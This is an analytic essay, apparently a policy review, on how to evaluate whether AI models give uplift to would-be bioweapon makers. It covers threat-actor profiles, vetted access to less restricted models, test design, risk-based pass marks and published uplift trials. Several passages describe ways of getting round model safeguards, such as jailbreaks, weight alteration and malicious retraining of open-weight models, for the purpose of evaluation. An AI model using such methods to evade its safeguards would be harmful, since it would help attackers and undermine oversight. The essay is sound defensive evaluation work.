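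The evidence is strongest that a model would speed up an insider's work. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 might save even experts substantial time, but much of the time saved would probably be in reading, planning and analysing data. The part of Ivins's work that looked suspicious was his late nights in the laboratory, which a model would shorten mainly by reducing the number of failed experiments.

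Help outside one's own specialty could matter more, since Aum's Seiichi Endo failed at work outside his. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), which describes a model built for biologists, offers some evidence. OpenAI and a gene-therapy company tested the model on unpublished RNA sequences and compared the results with 57 past scores from human experts. The best of ten attempts beat 95% of the experts at predicting what a sequence would do, and about 84% at generating new ones. A laboratory biologist with no computational training could use the model for such work. But these are OpenAI's own results from an entirely computational task, and an ordinary user may not know which of the ten attempts is best. The test also didn't measure hands-on work, which Endo needed help with.

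There is little evidence about planning beyond assumptions like those in Righetti's scenario. If Ivins was guilty, he planned the attack without AI, and well enough that investigators took nearly a year to find the mailbox he used.

A model might also answer questions that an insider would otherwise have to ask colleagues, who might become suspicious. The anthrax case gives this concern only modest support, because on the official account Ivins needed no accomplice, and the colleagues who noticed something wrong kept quiet. Colleagues matter more as a safeguard when the work takes several specialists. Asking a hosted model may also be riskier for the insider than asking a colleague, because the developer can keep a record of every question. Investigators read years of Ivins's emails, and today they would also ask for his chat logs. An open-weight model running on his own computer would leave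 no such record with a developer.

### Vetted users and less restricted models

AI companies now give some scientists and security specialists models that refuse fewer requests, because a safeguard that blocks a would-be poisoner's questions about a toxin also hinders someone developing the antidote. An insider and a novice may therefore be using different versions of the same model.

One of OpenAI's two routes for biologists lets vetted organizations use its ordinary models for biological work. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for verifiable identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Its terms on insiders include channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls such as periodic access reviews and background checks "where appropriate", and a named person responsible for insider threats. The customer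 must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can cut off access.

The second route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI opened to qualifying American companies in April 2026 and to eligible organizations worldwide in September. These organizations must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) describes a related programme that sponsors access for vetted outside developers who build tools for pandemic preparedness.

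Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, describing it as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. The two versions had the same knowledge but differed in which questions they would answer. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later version available to vetted cyber defenders and to life scientists, who apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

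Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* describes a separate Cyber Verification Program for security specialists whose work the ordinary safeguards may block, such as authorized tests of a system's defences. The program now has three levels of access instead of one. Organizations on the enterprise plan or the developer platform can apply for any of them, while customers on smaller paid plans can apply only for the level called Defense Access. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that approval goes to an organization, which then assigns it to groups of its own people.

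Much of the vetting concerns the employer. The US Army's biodefence laboratory would have passed easily in 2001, since it had a legitimate purpose, an institutional mission and secure facilities. But the army did not know enough about one employee, and a company that vets a customer relies on how well the customer knows its own staff. OpenAI sensibly requires a named person responsible for insider threats. However, the customer declares its insider-threat controls on a form, and the army's own forms did not prevent its failure.

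The number of people involved is more reassuring. Suppose a programme admits 10,000 biologists, and they attempt to build an epidemic weapon at the rate Righetti assumes for PhDs, 0.3 per million a year. That comes to 0.003 attempts a year, or one about every 330 years. The true figure could be higher, because people who want a less restricted model for bad reasons will be keener than most to join, and the rate excludes attacks like the anthrax letters. Someone could also steal a vetted user's password and gain access to the model, though not to the user's laboratory. Even if these factors raise the risk tenfold, opening the same model to everyone looks much riskier than opening it to 10,000 biologists.

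The small number of insiders doesn't justify testing only the public version of a model and applying the result to everyone. A model may refuse to help a novice but answer a vetted biologist in full. An insider's profile should therefore state which version the person can use, and the evaluator should test that version on work just outside the person's specialty.

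## How the choice of actor changes the test

Once evaluators have a profile, they still have to choose the tasks, recruit participants, decide what the comparison group may use, set a time limit, decide how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities, and say which score would be a cause for concern. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, a 2026 RAND report by Paskov, Lee, Brady and Worland, warns that the meaning of a result depends on design choices like these, which evaluators often leave implicit or document poorly. According to Zhang's account of the report, even small differences in participants' expertise, resources and constraints can have large and unexpected effects on measured performance.

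### From attributes to design decisions

Zhang suggests one rule of test design for each of his six attributes. The table restates them as decisions.

| Attribute | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | How hard evaluators work to bring out the model's abilities, and whether its safeguards stay on |
| Prior domain knowledge | Who takes part, and which steps the evaluator completes for them |
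| Organizational capacity | Whether participants work alone or divide the work over many sessions |
| Operational infrastructure | Which equipment and software they may use |
| Financial capacity | How many attempts and how much computing the test allows |
| Time horizon | How long the test lasts, including time to get used to the setting |

The rule on prior knowledge matters most when a model does a task by itself. Suppose the task has four steps and the model completes each of them half the time. Starting from scratch, it finishes in about 6% of attempts (0.5⁴). A biologist who can do three of the steps unaided needs help only with the fourth, so the relevant figure for that actor is 50%. Zhang solves this by giving the model the steps that the actor could already do. The evaluator then has to guess which steps those are, and overestimating what the actor can do will make the model look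 more dangerous than it is.

An actor with more money can also pay for more attempts. Zhang asks whether evaluators should count success within five attempts or within 100, and the answer should depend on how many the actor can afford.

### Zhang's two actors

Zhang's profiles of a radicalized researcher and a criminal group lead to quite different tests. The researcher has graduate training in microbiology, a shared university laboratory and several months to work. The group has five members under an informal leader, moderate funds, commercially available attack tools and at most a week.

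| | Radicalized researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | (S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4) | (S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2) |
| Main gap | Planning and logistics | Knowledge of the target and of attack methods |
| Tasks | Planning a project with many steps | Finding and explaining information, including research on a target |
| Participants | People with doctorates or in postdoctoral posts | Small teams with AI skills but little security training |
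| Setting | One person, a shared laboratory, almost no budget | Several linked sessions within a week, with the group's usual tools |
| Sign of concern | Better plans than the person would make alone | Faster research, and attacks that used to need more expertise |

Zhang proposes the tasks for both actors, as well as the participants for the first actor and the linked sessions for the second. The other entries follow from his tiers. A benchmark of biology facts would be a poor test for the researcher, who already knows most of them, but a knowledge test suits the criminal group fairly well.

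The researcher may have gaps in knowledge, so the test should also include some work just outside the participants' specialties. Seiichi Endo of Aum Shinrikyo failed at work just outside his own.

The mismatch between Zhang's description of the researcher's AI skill (S1) and his code for it (S2) also affects the test. An evaluator would test the public chatbot with its safeguards on if they followed the description, but a private copy beyond the developer's control if they followed the code. The criminal group's profile has a similar mismatch. Zhang describes the group's AI skill as intermediate, his name for S2, but codes it as S3, which would let the group build automated workflows.

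### Participants and the comparison group

Zhang reports that evaluators in this field have repeatedly learned to specify both the level and the domain of participants' expertise. "PhD biologist" gives only the level. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a sample paragraph for reporting an expert baseline of 15 people with relevant doctorates: six microbiologists, four synthetic biologists, three biochemists and two virologists. If the actor of concern is a virologist, only two of the 15 resemble the actor. Under the standard, developers should also disclose whether participants answered only questions in their own fields, because this can change the comparison a lot.

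A trial can represent two kinds of threat actor if it recruits participants similar to each. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, OpenAI did this in 2024 with 50 experts and 50 students.

The comparison group should be the same kind of people as the actor and have everything the actor already has except the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. For a novice, those tools might be a search engine and some textbooks. The criminal group already owns attack software, so a comparison group without it would make the model look more useful than it is. The researcher has a university library and colleagues who answer ordinary questions, so a trial that denied the comparison group both would also overstate the model's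 usefulness.

Zhang notes that people spend the first part of a session learning an unfamiliar environment, so a short test may end before they are working at full speed. A one-day trial could be roughly right for an impulsive attacker, but it is a very weak test of what someone could do with six months to sleep on a problem, read about it and try again. Few evaluators could pay volunteers for that long. A cheaper option is to let people practise first and then give them the part of the project where extra time would help most.

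### Elicitation and safeguards

Zhang wants evaluators to match elicitation to the actor's skill with AI and to write down the match before testing. For an S1 actor, evaluators might try jailbreaks. For an S4 actor, they could alter the model's weights, search systematically for the best prompts and build software that lets the model plan, use tools and act on the results. Chan and colleagues report that such software can make a system more capable than the bare model and can enable help that the bare model would have refused.

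What an actor can do depends on what other people share as well as on the actor's own skill. Zhang estimates that large-scale malicious retraining of an open-weight model costs $1 million to $10 million, far more than the researcher could afford. But if somebody else paid for it and posted the result online, anyone able to run a downloaded model could use it. Jailbreaks can spread the same way. Evaluators should therefore consider what an actor could get from others as well as what the actor could build.

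An open-weight model needs testing without safeguards, since users can remove them. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, it is better to test both with and without safeguards. The score with safeguards is closer to what an actor with ordinary access would get today, while the score without them is closer to what a vetted user, someone who stole the model or someone with a new jailbreak would get. If the scores differ widely, the developer is relying heavily on the safeguards and should test them just as thoroughly.

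### Writing the actor into the questions

Benchmarks have no human participants, so their questions have to reflect the actor being assessed. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, criticize earlier benchmarks for concentrating on sophisticated threats. They expect a state to ask detailed questions about advanced techniques, and a small extremist cell to ask basic ones about getting or making any biological agent at all. They also consider low-skill actors more likely to attempt an attack, and more likely to benefit from a model because they start with so little.

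Their framework covers only bacterial weapons. Ten specialists drew up a scheme with nine categories and 27 elements, and identified 117 tasks within it. Seven specialists and eight non-specialists then wrote questions an attacker might ask while doing each task. At least three people, including a specialist, worked on each one. The researchers cut the resulting 2,991 questions to 1,361 by removing duplicates, unclear questions, questions about terrorism in general and those that were easy to answer without AI. Only 268 of these (about a fifth) concern production. Many of the others are about planning, secrecy and choosing a target, which a test of laboratory knowledge would leave out.

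Having non-specialists write the questions is a sensible way to represent novices, but these writers were competent graduate students or people of similar ability, and at least two were studying terrorism or weapons proliferation. They may have known little biology, but they probably asked better questions than most novices would.

The cuts may also have biased the test by removing some of the questions most useful to novices. A beginner may struggle with a question that an experienced researcher can answer with a quick search, because the beginner might not recognize the right answer among the results. The specialists also labelled each task by how necessary it was, which circumstances it applied to and whether it was technical or operational, but not by the tier of actor it would stop. Without that label, two models could get the same total even if one mainly helps beginners and the other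 mainly helps experts. Recording who wrote each question would be an easy first step.

Ackerman and colleagues also show why a total score can mislead. A model might fail three-quarters of the questions, yet its correct answers could together give fairly complete instructions for one task. An expert stuck on that task would have what they needed, while a beginner would still need help with everything else.

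### Deriving the pass mark

A pass mark is the result at which a developer should become concerned. It depends on how many people the participants represent and how many of those people would try to do harm. Righetti's estimates are useful, though his attempt rates are partly guesswork and may be much too high.

The number of capable attempts that a model adds each year is roughly

people in the group × rise in the share who can do the laboratory work × attempt rate

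For a model that raises science graduates' success by ten percentage points, this is

20 million × 0.10 × 0.06 per million = 0.12

The rate of 0.06 per million is Righetti's figure for a world with AI help. With his rate for a world without it, 0.03, the result would be 0.06. For a model that made every PhD laboratory biologist capable, up from 20% now, it is

150,000 × 0.80 × 0.3 per million = 0.036

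A modest improvement among graduates therefore adds more than three times as many capable attempts as the largest possible improvement among PhDs. The gap narrows when the other obstacles are included, because Righetti expects PhDs to handle the rest of the operation much better. His summary table gives PhDs a 67% chance of completing it and the other two groups 33%. With these figures and his 20% chance that a release starts an epidemic, the graduates add about 0.8% to the annual risk and the PhDs about 0.5%. (His tables of results give 26% instead of 33%, which would make the graduates' added risk about a fifth smaller.) But no plausible model would make every PhD capable. If their success rate only doubled to 40%, as in Righetti's scenario, PhDs would add about 0.1%.

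The comparison changes if a model makes the weapon more harmful, as in Righetti's scenario with a 30% chance of an epidemic and 10 million deaths. The table applies each change separately to his rounded figures.

| Change | Added deaths a year, science graduates | Added deaths a year, PhD biologists |
|---|---|---|
| More people can do the laboratory work (graduates up 10 points, PhDs up 20) | 19,800 | 3,000 |
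| Nobody new is capable, but the weapon is worse | 5,000 | 15,100 |

For graduates, wider access does about four times as much damage as a more harmful weapon. For PhDs, a more harmful weapon does five times as much damage as wider access, and slightly more than making every PhD capable would (about 12,100). So a novice test should mainly measure whether people succeed who would otherwise have failed, while an expert test should measure whether the model leads skilled people to a more harmful result than they would have reached alone.

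The calculation can also start from an acceptable level of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer would accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the annual chance of an epidemic. The rise in laboratory success that would produce this increase differs for each group.

| Group | Rise in laboratory success that adds 0.1 points of annual risk |
|---|---|
| People without a science degree | 0.4 points |
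| Science graduates | 1.3 points |
| PhD laboratory biologists | 17 points |

A rise of five points would therefore be well above the pass mark in a trial with graduates but well below it in one with PhDs. The pass mark for PhDs is the least certain. If PhDs make attempts ten times as often as Righetti estimates, which is within his range, their pass mark falls to about 1.7 points, not far above the graduates' 1.3.

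Righetti bases his AI scenario on his own threshold, which is met when a randomized trial shows that an additional 10% of STEM graduates can make a virus as complex as influenza and a panel of experts judges AI-assisted attack plans "satisfactory". In practice, a trial would use harmless work of similar difficulty, which adds some doubt because the actual difficulty may differ.

A trial could detect whether a model has crossed a threshold of ten percentage points. If 1% of graduates succeed without the model and 11% with it, a trial with about 100 people in each group would have a good chance of finding the difference. With only ten people using the model, there would be a 31% chance that none succeeded. Detecting a rise of 1.3 points would take roughly 1,500 people in each group, many more than in any trial so far. A developer with a low tolerance for risk therefore can't wait for a trial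 to confirm that a model has crossed the threshold.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which tried out a protocol on volunteers, concludes that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do rather than aim for statistical power or a single yes-or-no answer. The details of a small trial are indeed more informative than its success rate. If nine of ten participants get stuck at the same step, a later model that solves that step deserves attention even if nobody in the trial finished. But a developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and without a pass mark set in advance, it can choose the standard after seeing the result.

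### Two ways to be wrong

A test on novices can miss the help a model gives experts. If novices get stuck early, they never reach the questions on which a model might help a specialist. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialized troubleshooting questions cited by Chan and colleagues, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own areas scored 22.1%. A novice might not know enough to ask any of those questions, so a trial with novices could show no uplift from a model that outscores specialists. The developer might then release the model with safeguards too weak to stop experts.

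An expert test can fail in the other direction by raising an alarm about help that novices can't use. Specialists ask precise questions, discard bad answers and fill in whatever the model leaves out. If they get something dangerous, it doesn't follow that a beginner would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, whose threshold concerns someone with only introductory biology experience. One of its planned tests measures models' answers about biological weapons relative to expert ability. A high score there would show that the model knows a great deal, but leave open whether G42's beginner could do anything with it. (G42 also hopes to run safe laboratory trials with human participants, which would come closer.)

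A false alarm mostly harms legitimate users, who get a model that refuses too much, while a missed danger could lead to deaths. This is a reason to act on an alarming expert result until a novice trial shows that it doesn't carry over. Expert tests are still not enough on their own, because experts can overlook help that matters to novices. For example, a microbiologist may see no value in a patient explanation of basic technique.

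Beginners' questions may also be too easy to distinguish between leading models, which may now all get nearly full marks on them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. To learn whether a new model helps novices more than the last one did, evaluators will probably have to watch novices use it.

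### One standard profile?

If every developer tested for the same actor, outsiders could compare the results, and no company could choose an actor that its model did not help. Zhang draws a parallel with the agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social records. A 2022 study by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that the ratings of six agencies agreed poorly, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in which attributes the agencies measured explained 38% of the disagreement. Most of the disagreement had other causes, so standardizing the attributes would have removed only part of it. Similarly, two developers could adopt an identical profile and still differ over tasks, scoring and elicitation.

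Shared tasks would remove some of that. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about uplift trials, and their solutions include standardized task libraries. A profile could come with its own tasks, comparison tools and time limit, and it could still be short. Magic, an AI coding company, describes one of its cyber actors as a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. That description covers knowledge, time and money, which is more than most developers' policies cover.

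The main objection to a single standard profile is that every developer would miss the same risks. If the standard actor were a science graduate, all developers could pass their tests while their models became steadily more useful to PhDs. Developers could also tune their models and safeguards to the standard test. A single profile also ignores differences between products. A company that releases open weights has to consider people who will retrain the model years from now, while one that runs a closed service may worry more about vetted customers.

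Two standard profiles would be better than one. A science graduate with no laboratory training would test whether a model widens access to dangerous capabilities, and a PhD biologist working just outside their own specialty would test whether it enables worse outcomes. Developers would add any other actors their own products made more dangerous. The extra cost would be considerable for human trials and small for automated tests. Liu and colleagues note that fully automated evaluations can run on many models with varied settings. Those settings could include the number of attempts and the steps the actor already knows.

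## What trials with novices and experts have found

In February 2026, two trials of how much AI models help novices with biology reported seemingly contradictory results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight weeks in a real laboratory and found no significant benefit from AI on the main outcome (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer and found that those with AI did about four times as well (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). (This Zhang is not the author of the six-attribute grid.) In July 2026, Amazon researchers published a larger study of attack planning, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which found material uplift for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological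 or nuclear ones.

| Trial | Who counted as a novice | People | Time | Comparison group | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | At most two weeks of hands-on practice in the relevant techniques | 153 | 39 four-hour sessions in eight weeks | Internet without AI | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without completed the core tasks (ratio 0.79) | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments | 57 | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Internet without AI | Accuracy of over 17% with AI and about 5% without (odds ratio 4.16) | 2.63 to 6.87 |
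| Threshold exceedance study | At least one college-level course in the relevant science but no completed degree in it (no minimum for nuclear) | 527 | Six hours, and four more for one group | Internet search | Material uplift for radiological weapons only | Significance tests, no intervals |

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Hong and colleagues tested whether such scores carry over to physical work. Their participants worked alone on five tasks that model virus production, using a harmless virus. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, without the classifiers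 that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals probably don't explain the result.

Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the three core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and a panel of specialists and forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

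The trial still provides some evidence against a large effect. A standard calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval for the difference between the groups, from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Righetti, a co-author of the trial, assumed a ten-point rise among science graduates in his AI scenario, and mid-2025 models probably didn't produce a rise that large in eight weeks. But a rise of only 1.3 points, which is well inside the interval, would on his figures add 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic.

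Measures of partial progress mostly favoured the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. An analysis not planned in advance estimated an average gain of 1.4-fold on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

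*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, calls this a positive trend. That seems fair, although the 21 steps provide much less evidence than 21 independent results would, because someone who gets past one step is more likely to reach the next.

The models gave participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group therefore asked for the right materials about as often as everyone else, although it put in its first requests sooner.

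Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The completion rates probably overstate how many of these novices could do the whole job. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. On the other hand, they were not allowed to study between sessions, as a determined attacker would. They also had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a photograph of their work.

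### Biology problems on a computer

Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups of novices. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternately with and without AI. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long computing task, either with or without AI.

Accuracy rose greatly, from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. "Four times as accurate" slightly overstates the benefit because the figure of 4.16, which Chan and colleagues also repeat, is an odds ratio.

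Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On virology troubleshooting, the novices averaged 28% with AI and 5% without, while the experts averaged 22%. On general molecular biology, the experts scored higher than the novices with AI, 33% to 25%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the tests don't measure most of what an expert does at work.

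The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, nearly twice as much as the novices who used them. Some participants evidently doubted or passed over correct answers, so a more skilled user might have done much better with the same models. The models' safeguards seem to have been less of an obstacle, since about 90% of the people with AI gave no sign of trouble with them.

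AI made no clear difference in one long virology task, where participants averaged 53% with AI and 58% without. Both groups had the key scientific paper, so the result suggests that much of AI's benefit elsewhere came from finding the right information. However, the researchers had left a required section out of the instructions for this task, and some models refused to help.

### Planning an attack

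Anthropic's early trials were much smaller. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports that in 2024 Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts in three groups and found no significant uplift. In 2025 it ran a planning trial with eight to ten people in each group. Compared with plans made without AI, plans made with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high and those made with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. That result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. But Anthropic's laboratory trial with eight people, also reported in 2025, found no evidence of uplift. Both 2025 trials were too small for their results to be certain.

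Amazon's study had over 500 participants. Each wrote a plan as a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties or, for nuclear weapons, as a smuggler with $75,000. One group had an unreleased AI model from the start, one had only internet search, and one planned without the model on one day and revised the plan with it on another. A panel of 67 specialists rated the plans without knowing which had been made with the model's help.

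Amazon counted uplift as *material* only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale. The model also had to improve both new plans and revised ones. Uplift met this standard only for radiological plans. Amazon then retrained the model, strengthened its filters and tested again, and reports that the uplift was no longer material.

This definition of uplift is strict. Someone who plans with a model from the start doesn't need it to fix an older plan, so a model that was excellent at helping with new plans but useless at fixing older ones would be dangerous without meeting the definition. Amazon reports that in at least one domain, the effects on new and older plans went in opposite directions.

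The study's second measure, the reliability of the plans, is harder to defend. Specialists estimated each plan's chance of success, and Amazon compared the average estimates with how often past plotters had gone on to use a weapon.

| Weapon | Past plots that led to use | Pass mark for delivery | Rated chance of delivery with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 214 of 387 | 55% | 11% |
| Biological | 23 of 89 | 26% | 7% |
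| Radiological | 3 of 42 | 7% | 23% |

The radiological plans got the highest rating, but their threshold for concern was also by far the lowest. Chemical plans with a 50% chance of success would have counted as unreliable, while radiological plans with an 8% chance would have raised concern. The comparison also leaves out the plans made without the model, so it can't isolate the model's contribution.

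The study's non-experts were less educated than the people developers usually have in mind. The biological group excluded anyone with a completed biology degree, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds both cover such people. Amazon's reason for this limit on education is that people above it can already plan an attack unaided. That may be true of an experienced microbiologist, but it is doubtful for a recent graduate. The study therefore provides little evidence about people with some training, who may have the most to gain.

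### Why the results differ

Chan and colleagues interpret the two February trials as a contrast between digital analysis and physical work, which is probably the main reason the results differed. A correct answer is enough to complete a written task, but in a laboratory the user still has to carry it out by hand. The popularity of YouTube fits this explanation, since a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to hold a pipette.

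The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Zhang and colleagues averaged scores over many questions, so every extra correct answer raised the result. Hong and colleagues counted people who finished three difficult tasks. A model that helps many more people finish the easiest task barely changes that count if nearly all of them then fail a harder one.

The novices also differed between the two trials. Half of those in the laboratory trial were studying or had studied a biological subject, so as a group they probably knew more biology than the philosophers and political scientists in the computer trial. But some people in the computer trial had experience of testing AI models and writing prompts. On the six-attribute grid, they would have less domain knowledge and more technical sophistication than the laboratory group. If a lack of skill with AI limits people, the laboratory trial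 may understate what its participants could have done after a few months of practice.

The two February trials used roughly the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so model differences can't explain much of the gap between their results. Model differences matter more in comparisons with older work. In 2024 RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI, but the models it used dated from the summer of 2023. All of these models are now old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do, and that warning gets more important with each new release.

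A result can sound large or small depending on how it is stated. The rise from 5% to 17% has been described both as "about four times" and as 12 percentage points. A gain of 12 points on a 100-point scale would just meet Amazon's rule. In the laboratory trial, the gain in growing cells was nearly 14 points, but there was no significant effect on the trial's main outcome.

What would a clear positive result mean for the risk? Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial to a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. That agrees well with Righetti's shares of the risk without AI (74% from PhD biologists, 19% from science graduates and 6% from everyone else). If laboratory success became five times as common in the last two groups and nothing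 else changed, the total would go from about 1 to 0.74 + 5 × 0.19 + 5 × 0.06, or 1.99. (The agreement may owe something to shared assumptions, since the institute's earlier survey was one of Righetti's sources.)

Newer models need new laboratory trials, which take months. Reflection, the company behind the *Beam Model Technical Report*, has begun some, but they are at an early stage. The company's small comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 is a weak test of Beam's effect on novices. Kimi K3 scored 59% on the molecular biology test and Beam 49%, so Beam would probably add little for someone who already had Kimi K3.

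### Trials with experts

Experts seem to gain at least as much from models as novices do when writing a plan. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the difference between the groups may be chance, but it runs against the idea that experts have nothing left to learn.

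Anthropic's later trials found larger effects. People with PhD-level training who used Claude Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well at planning the reconstruction of a virus as similar people with only the internet. Another trial of 33 biologists with PhD-level training, which Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, found average scores of 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without one, but the judges did not consider any of the plans fully viable.

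An improvement from 0.37 to 0.64 could mean that a plan has far fewer mistakes but would still fail because of those that remain, or that a competent laboratory would find the remaining mistakes within a week. A written trial can't show which is true, because nobody carries out the plan. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can make better use of a model's suggestions, so the gap between written and laboratory performance may be smaller for experts than it was for the novices they studied. This is a plausible guess, but it still needs to be tested in a laboratory trial with experts.

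Most of these trials also tested individuals, while the upper thresholds are mainly about teams. A virologist working alone with a search engine has no colleagues to ask, so a model can fill many gaps in their knowledge. A team with four relevant PhDs has fewer of these gaps, so the same model would probably add less. Or the team might benefit more, because its members could divide up the model's suggestions and test several at once.

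RAND's 2024 study came closer, since its participants planned in small teams, but it had only 15 teams, of several types, and used models that are now three years old. A better test would give teams of recent PhDs several weeks to work on a harmless project just outside their specialties, some teams with a model and some without. This would be expensive, but it would match the actor in Anthropic's upper threshold much more closely than a day of individual planning does.

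### Why the upper threshold is hard to rule out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it warned that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime" (quoted in Zhang). Extensive testing had not removed the doubt about state programmes.

A low score on a biology test used to be good evidence that a model couldn't help an expert much, but scores are now high across models. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, all 13 open-weight models scored between 43% and 59% on the molecular biology test, against a reference score of 33% for human experts. High scores remove the simplest argument that a model wouldn't help a weapons programme, though they don't show that it would.

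The remaining option, testing with experts, is slower and less conclusive. If ten experts each use a model to write a plan and none of the plans is viable, the true rate of viable plans could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 failures in a row, and experts are scarce and expensive. The experts would also have to resemble the staff of a state programme, with comparable time and equipment, for the result to apply to such a programme.

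Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that month that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This is a little too strong, because the laboratory trial did make a large effect on one kind of novice unlikely, and a bigger trial could have ruled out a smaller effect. Testing novices is limited mostly by money and time, but the situation for state programmes is much closer to what Krueger describes, because no evaluator can recruit the people whose performance is in doubt.

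### What developers conclude now

As of September 2026, Anthropic treats its models as having reached the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the upper one. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of which biological questions models refuse, summarizes Anthropic's reasoning for Claude Opus 4.8. The model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons, so Anthropic applied protections equivalent to ASL-3.

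The findings for successive models are hard to reconcile because Anthropic changed its upper threshold between assessments. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 to be effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6, and accepted that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7. So in February Anthropic could not confidently rule out the upper threshold for one model, and a few months later it placed a model that was probably at least as capable below the rewritten threshold, which requires that a model could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic may well be right about the new threshold, but this does not resolve its earlier doubt about state programmes, because the new threshold concerns a different question.

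OpenAI classifies GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and chemistry, its threshold for help to novices, but not as "Critical".

Google DeepMind's position is different. Its reports put both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for CBRN weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did reach an alert threshold, an earlier warning level, and Google DeepMind took precautions with both models. All three companies had strong general-purpose models with extra protections, so their practical positions were closer than the labels suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic say that a threshold has been reached or may have been, while Google DeepMind says that its own has not. Without a common actor and a common standard of proof, outsiders can't tell how much of that reflects the models. (OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both announced newer flagship models since these assessments.)

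Reflection rates Beam's effect on biological and chemical risk as "Limited", which means that the model causes no material change compared with similar open-weight models. By that standard, a model that outscores experts is acceptable if people can already download another that does. The reasoning is sound for one release, since people would still have Kimi K3 if Reflection withheld Beam. But if every developer reasons this way, increases in risk can add up unnoticed. OpenAI's 2021 baseline avoids this problem.

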